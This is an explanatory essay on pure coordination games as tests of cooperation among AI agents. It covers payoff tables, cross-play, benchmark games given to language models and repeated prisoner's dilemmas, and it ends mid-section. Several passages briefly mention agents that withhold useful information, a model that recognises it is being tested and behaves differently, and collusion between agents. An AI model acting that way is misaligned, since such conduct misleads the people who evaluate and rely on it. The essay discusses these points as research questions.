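# Pure Coordination Games as a Test of Cooperation in AI Systems

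## Games in which everyone wants the same outcome

In a pure coordination game, all the players want the same result but can still miss it, because it depends on choices they make separately. The usual example is choosing which side of the road to drive on. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) use such games to test whether programs can work together when none of them gains by cheating. Many other tests of cooperation are based on the prisoner's dilemma and its relatives, in which each player gains by letting the others down. Selfishness can therefore explain a failure in those games, but not in a pure coordination game.

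Failures of this sort happen on real streets. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra et al., 2026) describes a video in which two driverless taxis from Waymo meet at a narrow passage. Each car tries to let the other through, and neither gets through. Giving way works well among assertive human drivers, who take the gap, and it causes a jam only when both cars do it. A 21-second clip described in Miami New Times' *Waymo standoff blocks Miami Beach intersection* appears to show a second case. Two Waymo cars sit motionless at an intersection while traffic builds up, until one of them turns right. Waymo had not commented when the newspaper published, so the cause is unconfirmed.

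Hayler and colleagues turned the scene at the narrow passage into a game called Narrow Tunnel. Two agents (programs that choose their own actions) start at opposite ends of a row of five tiles and have to swap ends. The middle tile is narrow and holds only one agent, while the other tiles hold two. On each turn, both agents simultaneously choose to move left, move right or stay. If both try to enter the narrow tile, neither moves, and they cannot pass through each other there either. The pair loses one point every turn until the swap is complete. Because they share this loss, neither agent has a reason to prefer going first. One has to go while the other waits, but the rules don't specify which.

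The same tunnel would be a different game if each driver were in a hurry and counted only its own delay. Each would then prefer to go first, so their interests would conflict. Whether the tunnel poses a pure coordination problem therefore depends on what the drivers want as well as on the road layout. A payoff table is the standard way to record those preferences.

### Six small games

A player is any person or program whose choice affects the result. A payoff is a number that represents how much a player values a result, taking into account everything the player cares about. Shoham and Leyton-Brown explain in their textbook *Multiagent Systems* (2009) that the absolute size of these numbers has no meaning, because doubling all of one player's payoffs, or adding ten to each, does not change that player's preferences.

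A strategy is a plan for choosing actions, and in the games below it can be a single action. An equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. A dominant action is one that serves a player best whatever the others do, so a player who has one doesn't need to predict the others. In the tables that follow, one player picks the row and the other picks the column, at the same time and without talking. The row player's payoff comes first.

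The simplest case is pure matching. Two drivers approach each other in a country with no traffic rules:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two drivers approaching each other on a road have identical interests, since both want to keep to the same side and avoid a collision. Both keeping left and both keeping right are equilibria, and neither is better. If each driver tosses a coin, they collide half the time. Studying the payoffs more carefully will not help them choose a side, so they need something other than the payoffs to go by, such as a law, a habit or a focal point, meaning an option that stands out to all players for reasons other than its payoff.

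In Hi-Lo the players still need to match, but one match is better for both:

| | High | Low |
|---|---|---|
| High | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Low | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The players' interests coincide here too, and almost everyone sees at once that High is the sensible choice. But the worse match, in which both choose Low, is also an equilibrium, because a player who expects the other to choose Low does best by choosing Low. Neither player therefore has a dominant action.

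The stag hunt adds danger. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, or each can settle for a hare alone. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, give it these payoffs:

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 1, 1 | −1.2, 0 |
| Hare | 0, −1.2 | 0, 0 |

Both hunters like hunting the stag together best, and this is an equilibrium, as is both hunting hare. A hunter who goes after a hare gets 0 whatever the partner does, while one who goes after the stag alone loses 1.2. With these payoffs, the stag is the better choice only for a hunter who thinks the partner is more than about 55 percent likely to join in. The hunters' interests do not fully align, because if one of them is going to hunt the stag alone, each would rather it were the other. Strictly, then, the stag hunt is a mixed-motive game, one in which interests partly agree and partly conflict. The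 conflict is mild enough for communication to resolve. As Dafoe and colleagues explain, a hunter who announces "Stag" and is confident of being believed does best by hunting the stag.

Battle of the Sexes has a misleading reputation. A couple want to see a film together, but the row player prefers film A and the column player film B:

| | Film A | Film B |
|---|---|---|
| Film A | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Film B | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

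In the Battle of the Sexes, two people want to see a film together but prefer different films. This is a mixed-motive game because the players disagree about which match is best, though writers often classify it as a coordination game, since it has two equilibria and the players need to match. If the two go to different films, they may have misjudged each other, or each may have held out for their own choice. A test that uses this game will have trouble telling these explanations apart.

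In the prisoner's dilemma the conflict decides everything. Shoham and Leyton-Brown tell it as a story about two people on one computer network. Correct software (C, for cooperate) slows down when traffic is heavy; defective software (D, for defect) does not. The payoffs are delays in milliseconds, with a minus sign:

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| C | −1, −1 | −4, 0 |
| D | 0, −4 | −3, −3 |

Defecting saves a user one millisecond whether the other cooperates or defects, so D is dominant. But if both users defect, each waits three milliseconds instead of the one they would wait if both cooperated. A game like this, in which each player gains by not cooperating but all are better off if all cooperate, is a social dilemma.

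A public goods game is a social dilemma for a group. Suppose four players hold 10 points each and can keep them or put them in a common pot. The organiser doubles the pot and divides it equally among all four, whoever paid in. One player's payoff then depends on how many of the other three contribute:

| | 0 others | 1 other | 2 others | 3 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
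| Keep | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |

Keeping the points earns a player 5 more in every column, so it is the dominant strategy. Each player ends with 10 points if all four keep and 20 if all four contribute.

There is a way to measure how much of a two-player game is shared and how much is contested. Any such game splits in exactly one way into a game with a single shared payoff and a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. *Cooperative Equilibrium* (2014) credits the observation to Kalai and Kalai, and *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) contains a proof. The arithmetic is easy. In each cell the shared part is the average of the two payoffs, and the contested part is half the difference between them. Reading each table from top left to bottom right, row by row, gives:

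| Game | Shared part | Contested part (row player's side) |
|---|---|---|
| Pure matching | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Hi-Lo | 2, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Stag hunt | 1, −0.6, −0.6, 0 | 0, −0.6, 0.6, 0 |
| Battle of the Sexes | 1.5, 0, 0, 1.5 | 0.5, 0, 0, −0.5 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | −1, −2, −2, −3 | 0, −2, 2, 0 |

Battle of the Sexes combines a pure matching game with a conflict over half a point. The shared part of the stag hunt resembles Hi-Lo with a penalty for failing to match. If the hunters split that penalty evenly, a hunter would need to be only about 27 percent sure that the partner will hunt stag to do the same, so the private risk accounts for roughly half of the confidence the original game requires.

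The prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, has no coordination problem once the conflict is removed. In its shared part, switching from D to C gains the pair one millisecond whatever the other user does, so cooperation is dominant. An agent that cared only about the pair could play this part perfectly without considering what its partner would do. The same is true of the public goods game above, where each contribution adds 10 points to the group's total however many others contribute.

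One weakness of the split is that it compares the two players' payoffs directly, although their scales are arbitrary. Doubling one driver's payoffs in the road game creates a contested part, even though the drivers still agree completely. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* uses a different division, which separates out the parts of a payoff that don't affect anyone's choice.

### Three standards of common interest

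Researchers who write about common interest do not all mean the same thing by it, and the differences affect what a failure can prove.

The strictest standard requires that all players receive the same payoff in each outcome. Shoham and Leyton-Brown call games that meet it common-payoff games, and give "pure coordination games" and "team games" as other names. Pure matching, Hi-Lo and Narrow Tunnel all qualify.

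A looser standard requires only that the agents rank the outcomes identically. Dafoe and colleagues define pure common interest as the case in which any increase in one agent's payoff goes with an increase in the others' payoffs, so the amounts may differ. Often the difference in amounts doesn't matter in practice. If one driver values a safe passing at 2 and the other at 1, they still want the same outcome, because payoffs that differ only in scale and starting point describe the same preferences.

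Players who rank every result the same way can still want different plans when the results are uncertain. Suppose two players agree on which of three results is best, middling and worst, but one values them at 10, 6 and 0 and the other at 10, 4 and 0. A plan with an even chance of the best or the worst result is worth 5 on average to each of them. The first player would rather have the middling result for certain, while the second would rather gamble. Most team tasks involve some uncertainty, so identical rankings don't guarantee that teammates will want the same plan.

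Other studies give each agent its own payoff and set the group's total or average payoff as the goal. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) describes a version in which each learning agent has a separate, possibly private reward and the aim is to raise the average. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) uses a version for large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. The agents earn revenue for completing tasks, which require pieces of information that other agents hold. An agent neither gains nor loses by sending a piece. The written instruction is to maximise the revenue of the whole system.

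In theory, such an instruction turns any game into one of common interest, even the prisoner's dilemma. The two network users together wait 2 milliseconds if both cooperate, 4 if one does and 6 if neither does, so a user who wants to minimise the total will cooperate. But this works only if the agent adopts the instruction as its goal. Yadav and colleagues call the difference between the stated goal and the agent's own payoff the "instruction-utility gap". In their environment, a purely selfish agent has no reason either to send information or to withhold it. A bad score can therefore come from the agent's disposition as well as from a lack of skill, an ambiguity that identical payoffs are supposed to remove.

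How well they remove it depends on the kind of agent. The shared reward itself shapes the behaviour of an agent trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error with rewards. A language model that plays from a written description receives the shared payoff only as text in its prompt, much as it would receive an instruction to maximise the total. So for language models, the gap between the strictest standard and the instructed total is probably narrower than the definitions suggest.

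### Teams that act over time

Each table above covers a single choice. For tasks that unfold over many steps, AI researchers use a model with an unwieldy name, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It consists of

- a set of agents, each with its own available actions;
- a set of states the world can be in;
- a rule for how likely each next state is, given the present state and everyone's actions;
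- a rule for what each agent observes, which may be only part of the state;
- one reward function for the whole team;
- a time limit, and a discount factor that sets how much later rewards count.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the actions taken in it. An agent's policy, or strategy, maps the history of what that agent has seen and done to its next action. The team seeks a set of policies, one for each member, that maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards. Because all members share one reward, a Dec-POMDP has identical payoffs. Most of the difficulty comes from the separate observations, since each member has to act without knowing what the others have seen.

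Cat & Dog, one of the games Hayler and colleagues use, is about as small as a Dec-POMDP gets. Alice sees an animal, either a cat or a dog, that a wall hides from Bob. She can switch on a lamp on Bob's side or leave it off, at no cost. Bob sees the lamp and guesses the animal. A right guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can also pay 5 points to remove the wall, after which Bob simply looks, and the pair ends up with 5. (Either player may also quit for a small sure reward.)

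A pair can get a perfect score with either of two signalling codes, lamp on for cat or lamp on for dog. Suppose one laboratory trains a pair of agents that settles on the cat code, and another trains a pair that settles on the dog code. In self-play, where an agent is tested with copies of itself or the partner it was trained with, both pairs score 10. In cross-play, agents that were produced independently are tested together. Hayler and colleagues compute the cross-play score by letting the two agents play each role in turn and averaging the results. Here the average is −10, because Bob reads every signal backwards. If Alice thinks a stranger is equally likely to use either code, signalling gives her an expected score of 0, while removing the wall gives her 5.

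Researchers use cross-play to test for zero-shot coordination, which means coordinating with an independently developed partner without having practiced together or agreed on how to handle the particular task. The designers may agree beforehand on general principles for building agents, but not on task-specific conventions, such as turning the lamp on to mean "cat."

Self-play can also be hard, because two identical agents in symmetrical positions tend to do the same thing, and Narrow Tunnel requires them to do different things. The Waymo cars at the narrow passage came from one company, and their shared caution caused the problem.

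### What can go wrong without selfishness

Some failures come from having several equally good options. The drivers without traffic rules and the agents in the tunnel both face this problem, though the drivers have to make the same choice and the agents have to take complementary roles. They may all understand the game perfectly, but they lack a reason to settle on one solution that their partner would also settle on.

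Other failures occur because players have different information. For example, Alice might know which animal is there, while Bob has to name it. A team can fail this way even when its task has a single best plan, if the member who needs a fact never receives it or misreads the signal that carried it.

Players can also fail to coordinate because each brings a different convention that has worked before. A convention is a shared rule for acting or reading signals that works only if partners also follow it, and another rule would usually have worked as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) retells David Hume's example of two men in a rowing boat, who must synchronise their strokes to move at all and do so without any explicit agreement. If one of them rowed with a stranger used to a different rhythm, the pair might not move at first, even if both were competent rowers.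 Self-play cannot reveal this weakness because the players learned their conventions together.

Agents that learn as a team may also never find a good joint strategy. Du and colleagues explain that a single team reward does not show whose action earned it, because an agent that helps and an agent that gets in the way receive the same reward. Each agent's partners also change as it learns, so behaviour that worked earlier may stop working. And the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, which makes good combinations hard to find.

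Finally, an agent may fail to give help that it could give. When all agents receive identical payoffs, withholding useful information is a mistake, because it lowers the agent's own payoff as much as anyone else's. When agents have separate payoffs and are instructed to maximise the total, as in the environment of Yadav and colleagues, withholding information does not lower the agent's own payoff. An evaluator cannot tell from the group's score alone whether the agent failed to see that its help was useful, or saw this and sent nothing.

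## Whether cooperation research neglects pure coordination

The complaint that AI research neglects pure coordination is fairly new, and an older complaint was the opposite. In 1997 the computer scientist Sarit Kraus urged researchers on multi-agent systems to study mixed motives as well as common interest. Dafoe and colleagues cite her as a forerunner, along with Panait and Luke's 2005 review of machine learning in cooperating groups, which mostly kept to pure common interest. The newer complaint fits the games that researchers now give to language models much better than it fits multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn in a shared environment.

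### Agents that learn together

By 2020, the best-known results in game-playing AI had come from competitive games such as chess, go, poker and StarCraft. One technical reason is that in a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum expected payoff whatever the opponent does, so the designer of a poker program doesn't need to know who the opponent will be. Hi-Lo offers no such guarantee, since a player who chooses High gets nothing if the partner chooses Low.

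Dafoe and colleagues saw reinforcement learning research turning towards games of common interest, such as the card game Hanabi and the cooking game Overcooked. They welcomed the move away from pure rivalry, but also wanted research on mixed motives to complement this work, because problems of trust, deception and commitment arise when interests partly conflict.

Five years later, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, similarly reported that most work on multi-agent learning had until recently dealt with either pure cooperation or pure competition, and that much of the work on cooperation in AI looked only at common interest. If that is right, the field neglected mixed-motive games, not common-interest ones. Its standard model of a team, the Dec-POMDP, also assumes common interest, since it gives every member the same reward by definition.

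Dafoe and colleagues also tried to measure the balance. They used keywords such as "chess", "social dilemma" and "coalitional" to sort multi-agent papers into common interest, mixed motives and conflicting interest, then looked at which papers different fields cite. In machine learning and reinforcement learning, about 10–15 percent of the citations to multi-agent work went to papers on pure conflict, compared with 2 percent in economics and 4 percent in other multi-agent research. They concluded that reinforcement learning had underexplored both mixed-motive and common-interest games.

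These numbers suggest that machine learning leaned towards contests more than neighbouring fields did. They don't show whether it neglected common interest, because they don't separate common interest from mixed motives. Keywords are also an imprecise way to classify research, and Dafoe and colleagues call the method a rough proxy. In a team contest such as Capture the Flag, the two teams are in conflict while the members of each team share an interest, so a single label leaves out one of these facts. A citation also doesn't show which problem the citing researcher was working on. Dafoe and colleagues mention a method that researchers developed for poker and later used to improve play in mixed-motive games, so a paper that cites poker research may itself be about cooperation.

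### Games given to language models

With language models, one can count the games directly. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games in eight categories. Ten of the games come under "cooperation" and six under "coordination". Their rules and payoffs give a different picture from the category names:

| Affonso's category | Games | Interests of the players |
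|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | Four prisoner's dilemmas, three public goods games, diner's dilemma | Social dilemma |
| Cooperation | Commons dilemma, El Farol bar | Mixed: players compete for limited room |
| Coordination | Two versions of Battle of the Sexes | Mixed: players prefer different matches |
| Coordination | Two stag hunts | Mixed: one player can profit from the other's failure |
| Coordination | Matching pennies | Zero-sum |
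| Coordination | Focal point | Pure common interest |

The diner's dilemma is a public goods game in which a group splits a restaurant bill equally. A cheap dish costs 5 and is worth 5 to the diner, while an expensive one costs 15 and is worth 12. With two diners, choosing the expensive dish adds 7 to a diner's enjoyment but only 5 to their half of the bill, so both order it and end up 3 points worse off than if both had ordered the cheap one.

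The cooperation category includes a little coordination. In the commons dilemma, players harvest from a shared stock and keep what they take, but everyone gets nothing if the total exceeds 70. In a single round, any two harvests that add up to exactly 70 form an equilibrium. The players need to choose compatible shares, but each wants the larger one, so the game is closer to Battle of the Sexes than to the prisoner's dilemma. In the El Farol game, going to a bar is better than staying at home only if fewer than 60 percent of the players go. The players therefore need to make different choices, though all of them would probably like to be among those who go.

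The games classed as coordination also contain conflict, and Affonso's two stag hunts contain a good deal more of it than Dafoe and colleagues' version. In both of Affonso's games, unlike in that version, a hunter who chooses hare earns more if the partner hunts stag than if the partner also chooses hare (3 points instead of 2 in the standard game). Choosing stag also requires more confidence that the partner will do the same, above two-thirds in the standard game and above three-quarters in the riskier one.

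Matching pennies doesn't belong with the other games, because one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. Affonso scores coordination games by the share of rounds in which the choices match, but two players at equilibrium in matching pennies will match half the time on average, so good play by both looks like mediocre coordination. In a stag hunt, two players who choose hare in every round get a perfect score on the same measure, even though both would earn more by choosing stag.

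That leaves the focal-point game, in which players must, without talking, converge on an option that stands out. It is a pure coordination game, but the procedure may make it a weaker test of coordination. The game runs for ten rounds and players see the full history, so a pair that has matched once can repeat the choice. Affonso's general procedure also replaces option names with neutral letters, such as Q and X, and shuffles their order. This is a sensible precaution in a prisoner's dilemma, but in a focal-point game an option's name or position may be what makes it stand out.

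Two games in the "risk" category could also qualify. One is a signalling game and the other involves cheap talk, meaning non-binding messages that don't directly affect payoffs. Affonso's specification gives no payoffs for either game, so it is unclear whether sender and receiver want the same thing. Between one and three of the 38 games therefore qualify.

*SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) offers 22 games, but none in which all the players have the same interests. Six are small repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma, Battle of the Sexes and rock-paper-scissors. Four are economic, such as public goods and bargaining. There are also four games of bluffing and two of shifting alliances, in which each player plays for themselves.

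The remaining six, such as Werewolves, come closest. In these games two teams compete, some players hide which team they are on, and the members of a team win or lose together. In Chameleon, for example, four players know a secret word and a fifth does not. The four have to show one another that they know the word without giving it away. This is a common-interest problem between allies, because they have to send and read hints and have no reason to mislead one another. But SocialGym gives every seat on a team to the same model, so a model's allies are always copies of itself, and it might do well even if it couldn't follow an unfamiliar partner's hints.

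The scoring is a further obstacle. He and colleagues group Battle of the Sexes, the stag hunt, public goods and the centipede game (in which two players take turns deciding whether to let a growing prize grow further) as "cooperation and coordination games". For each, they report how often a model outscored the other models in the game, and a tie does not count as a win. If all four hunters bring down the stag together, they tie, so none of them gets a win. A couple in Battle of the Sexes who take turns choosing the film for ten rounds also tie. He and colleagues acknowledge that the figures describe relative results and don't show how often a group succeeded.

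Some earlier benchmarks that surveys still cite also seem to neglect pure coordination. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) lists the ten games in GTBench, a 2024 benchmark. Seven are contests that one side wins, including tic-tac-toe, Connect-4 and a simplified form of poker. The other three, a blind auction, a negotiation and the repeated prisoner's dilemma, are mixed-motive games.

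TMGBench is meant to be exhaustive. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models* as a set of 144 two-player, two-action games. There are exactly 144 such games if each player ranks the four possible outcomes without ties and swapping the names of the actions doesn't count as a new game. The two players agree on the whole ranking in only six of them. In four of those six, at least one player has a dominant action and the partner only has to respond to it, so there is little to coordinate. The other two are versions of Hi-Lo and mirror images of each other. The driving game, in which both sides of the road are equally good, isn't among the 144 because it needs a tie.

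Some of this is hard to see because of how the word "coordination" is used. Both surveys mention Battle of the Sexes as their example of a coordination game that language models play badly, so someone who searches this literature for "coordination" will keep finding a mixed-motive game. Some studies use only one dilemma. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports a tournament consisting only of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, in which language models played against classical strategies for 50 rounds, or with a 5 percent chance of stopping after each round. The design is reasonable for the paper's stated purpose of studying behaviour in a competitive setting, but it would be a poor basis for judging whether the same models can work as a team.

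A handful of suites does not cover all the research, and some language-model tests do involve common interest. Examples are Narrow Tunnel, Cat & Dog and, if a group goal set by instruction counts as common interest, the information-sharing environment of Yadav and colleagues. Such tests tend to be specialised studies. The broad collections, which people are more likely to consult for a general view of how a model behaves towards others, include little pure coordination.

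### Whether an easy case deserves more attention

A shortage of pure coordination games matters only if the games are useful, and *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) questions how useful they are. Baumann accepts that games of pure common interest are a step towards cooperative agents, but calls them a particularly easy case that sidesteps much harder problems. Baumann also argues that pure common interest is rare. Real relationships almost always mix common and conflicting interests, and this mixture gives rise to bargaining, mistrust, deception, broken commitments and politics. An agent whose partners have always fully shared its interests has had no practice with any of these.

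The first part is more convincing for people than for machines. Two footballers on the same team both want to win, but each may also want to score the winning goal. Software agents can have exactly the same objective, because somebody can give it to them. Hammond and colleagues think common-interest settings will most likely arise when one person or company deploys several agents on a single job, perhaps because parts of the job must run at the same time, or because one agent should be able to take over if another fails.

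A human and an AI assistant could also have a pure common interest. Dafoe and colleagues point out that this happens when alignment succeeds, so that the machine's preferences are what the human intends. They call this "an edge case" among cooperation problems. An assistant that is only partly aligned is a mixed-motive partner. Still, it seems useful to know whether a human and a successfully aligned assistant would get in each other's way despite having the same goal.

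Game-theoretic work on alignment rarely starts from that picture. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that mostly treat training as a zero-sum contest between two policies, each trained to produce the answer that people prefer. It mentions games with a shared objective only briefly. But the contests are tools for training a model, so we can't learn much from them about how the finished assistant would work with its user.

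Hammond and colleagues partly agree with Baumann on the second part, that cooperation is easy when agents share interests. They divide failures among agents into three kinds. Miscoordination means that agents with the same clear objective fail to align their behaviour to achieve it. Conflict covers failures between agents with different goals. Collusion is undesirable cooperation, such as between firms that should be competing on price. They call miscoordination the simplest kind of cooperation failure and expect it to ease as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about others, but greater capability may make conflict and collusion worse.

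They reason that agents that want the same thing have no motive to lie to one another, so one can announce what it will do and the rest can fit in with it. That leaves cases where communicating is too slow, takes too many resources or is ruled out for privacy, and cases where the agents don't notice that there is anything to agree on. The last of these seems the most troublesome, since a better communication channel doesn't help an agent that sees no reason to use it.

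Hammond and colleagues illustrate the problem with a driving experiment. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American practice of moving right to let an emergency vehicle pass, and another on an Indian convention of moving left. A second model described each traffic scene to the two drivers, which then chose their actions. The specialised pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the extra training. GPT-3.5 is very old by now, and the experimenters created the clash of rules deliberately, so the result shows how such a failure can happen but not how often it would. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) also lists coordination failure, in which agents work at cross-purposes, as a multi-agent risk distinct from collusion, though listing a risk doesn't show how large it is.

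The better reply to Baumann comes from Baumann's own account of the hard problems. Baumann complains that the repeated dilemmas researchers have studied have a single, clear cooperative outcome, whereas real problems have many outcomes that could count as cooperative. The agents have to settle on the same one, even if they have different ideas of fairness or beliefs about the situation. This is equilibrium selection combined with a conflict of interest. Agents that can't settle on a shared solution when their interests align seem unlikely to manage it when their interests conflict. So a common-interest game can be worth running even if such games are rare in the world, because selfishness can't explain a failure in one, so the failure points to a missing skill. Passing it would not show that the agents can bargain or keep promises.

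Some researchers in cooperative AI object to toy games like the prisoner's dilemma for reasons that have nothing to do with pure coordination. They object that language models change their choices when the story around a game changes, and that the famous games are probably in the models' training data. A model may also cooperate only because it lacks the strategic competence to pursue its own payoff, so its cooperation doesn't show that a more capable successor would cooperate. And a model may recognise that it is being tested and act accordingly.

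These critics are mainly worried about mixed motives, which they expect to become more common as agents with different owners meet, and they don't ask for games of common interest. They propose to measure separate properties of an agent, such as how well it models others, whether it shares or protects private information, whether it keeps commitments against its own interest, and whether it can identify equilibria. Other experiments would establish how each property affects the outcome when agents interact, and full simulations would then check the predictions. Some of these properties, such as modelling a partner or passing on information, would be easier to measure where no agent has a motive to deceive. But testing whether an agent keeps commitments against its own interest requires a game in which it could gain by breaking them. Switching to games of common interest also wouldn't answer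 the critics' worries about framing and training data, since the choice of which side of the road to drive on is almost as famous as the prisoner's dilemma.

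## What the prisoner's dilemma and public goods games test

The standard one-round social dilemma tests selfishness but barely tests coordination, while repeated versions can also be a severe test of coordination.

### Playing for the best total

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, use the most familiar payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. A player's choice affects its own score and the pair's total like this:

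| Partner's choice | Own score: cooperate | Own score: defect | Total: cooperate | Total: defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Defect | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |

As in the network version of the game, defecting is the dominant strategy for a player that tries to maximize only its own points, and cooperating is dominant for one that tries to maximize the total. Two copies of a one-line program that always cooperates would therefore score as well as two altruists.

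The same holds for the four-player public goods game described earlier. A lone free-rider ends with 25 points and the three givers with 15 each, so the group's total is 70 instead of the 80 it would be if all four gave.

This argument depends on the payoffs, because some prisoner's dilemmas leave altruists with a coordination problem. If a lone defector got 7 instead of 5, the total would be 6 for mutual cooperation, 7 when one player defects and 2 for mutual defection. Two altruists would then want exactly one of them to defect and would have to work out which. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, note that researchers often exclude such cases by requiring mutual cooperation to give the highest total. If a lone defector still got 5 but the cooperator lost 4, the totals would be 6, 1 and 2, and the altruists would be playing a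 version of Hi-Lo.

The argument also assumes complete altruism. Suppose a player values its partner's points half as much as its own. With the standard payoffs, defecting against a cooperator is then worth 5 and cooperating 4.5, but against a defector, cooperating is worth 2.5 and defecting 1.5. This player does best by doing the opposite of its partner, so it has to predict what the partner will do. It can choose without predicting only if the weight it puts on its partner's points is below a quarter or above two-thirds.

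### What the dilemmas do measure

A single round tests restraint, meaning whether an agent gives up a sure gain to avoid harming others. Further rounds with the same partner also test reciprocity and punishment, since each player can respond to what the other did. If partners change but can see one another's records, the game tests how agents build and use reputations. If players can sign binding agreements, it tests whether they can find and accept a commitment that removes the temptation to defect.

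Willis and colleagues' experiment mainly tests reciprocity. They asked two older models, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to write complete strategies with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude, then ran the strategies as code in matches of 1,000 rounds. Most of the cooperative strategies opened by cooperating and then roughly copied the partner's last move, a policy called tit-for-tat. With the basic prompt, ChatGPT-4o's cooperative strategies averaged 3.00 points a round against one another. Its aggressive strategies averaged only 2.09 against the cooperative ones, which retaliated.

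### How repetition brings coordination back

The best reply to the argument about totals is that many studies repeat the dilemma, which gives it many equilibria. Even entirely selfish players then have to settle on one.

Suppose that after each round there is a fixed probability δ of another. (A player who values each round at δ times the one before faces the same arithmetic, so δ also measures patience.) The partner cooperates until betrayed and then defects for ever, a strategy called grim trigger. Cooperating throughout earns 3 points a round, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ) on average. Defecting at once earns 5 points now and 1 point in each later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good if

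3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5. Above that level, two selfish players who both use grim trigger are in equilibrium. But two players who always defect are also in equilibrium at any δ, since cooperating with someone who never cooperates only loses points. With a 75 percent chance of another round, the expected totals for the row player are:

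| | Partner: grim trigger | Partner: always defect |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 12 | 3 |
| Always defect | 8 | 4 |

This is a stag hunt. In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms (2001) works through a similar case and concludes that repetition changes the problem of cooperation without solving it, because players still need enough trust to try for the better equilibrium. In the table, a player should choose grim trigger if it thinks its partner is at least 20 percent likely to do the same. This threshold rises to 50 percent at δ = 0.6 and 100 percent at δ = 0.5.

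People often fail to reach the better equilibrium. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data on 2,415 people from 15 papers on the prisoner's dilemma, mostly from games that ended after a random number of rounds. By the seventh repeated game, once players had some experience, 49 percent cooperated in the first round when cooperation could be an equilibrium, compared with 14 percent when it could not. The figure rose only to 56 percent in games where grim trigger was a better choice than always defecting for a player who thought the partner equally likely to do either.

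An experiment by Vespa, Weidman and Wilson (2021), in *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, makes it unlikely that low cooperation reflects a taste for defecting, in at least one setting. Four people played a repeated dilemma. Each earned $20 if all four cooperated, but a cooperator earned $2 if anyone defected. A defector earned $29 if the other three cooperated and $11 otherwise. With a 75 percent chance of another round, grim trigger is worth playing if there is at least a 33 percent chance that all three partners follow it. If their choices are independent, each partner must be about 69 percent likely to follow it, since 0.69 cubed is roughly 0.33. In pairs with the same payoffs, the single partner needs to be only 33 percent likely to follow it.

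First-round cooperation was about 50 percent in pairs and 3.5 percent in groups of four, where it fell below 1 percent in later rounds. When Vespa and colleagues let the four players chat before each repeated game, cooperation after the first round reached 80 percent. The messages were not binding and the payoffs were the same, so most of the earlier failure to cooperate seems to have been a failure to coordinate. Chatting might also have made people feel friendlier or more obliged to one another, but the same chat did not produce lasting cooperation when the chance of a further round was cut to 50 percent, which made cooperation barely an equilibrium.

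The repeated game contains a conflict that the two-strategy table leaves out. *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems* points out that it has several efficient equilibria that favour different players. For example, one player might insist on defecting in every fourth round while the partner always cooperates. The demanding player would average 3.5 points a round and the partner 2.25, which is still better for both than constant defection. If both insist on the larger share and punish refusal for ever, they can end up with 1 point a round each. So a bad score in a repeated dilemma may come from mistrust or a disagreement over shares, as well as from the temptation to defect.

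### Noise and thresholds

Mistakes make it harder to choose a shared strategy. In some of their matches, Willis and colleagues gave each player a 10 percent chance in every round of playing the opposite of its chosen action. The first mistake comes after about five rounds on average, and two grim-trigger players then intend to defect for the rest of the match. Two tit-for-tat players do better, but after one mistake they start taking turns punishing each other. Over a long match, all four combinations of actions become equally common, so each player averages 2.25 points per round instead of the 3 points for mutual cooperation.

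To avoid this, both players need compatible rules for what counts as a punishment and when it is over. In *It's Payback Time*, Bigoni, Casari and colleagues propose a strategy called Payback. It resembles tit-for-tat but can be sustained in equilibrium in a noisy game they re-analysed, whereas tit-for-tat cannot. They found that the risk of trying Payback when unsure what the partner will do could explain how cooperation varied in the experiment.

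Thresholds bring back coordination even in a single round. Suppose the four players in the public goods game must each give all 10 points or nothing, and a project pays everyone 15 points if at least three contribute. If fewer do, the contributions are lost. The group's totals are then:

| Contributors | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group total | 40 | 30 | 20 | 70 | 60 |

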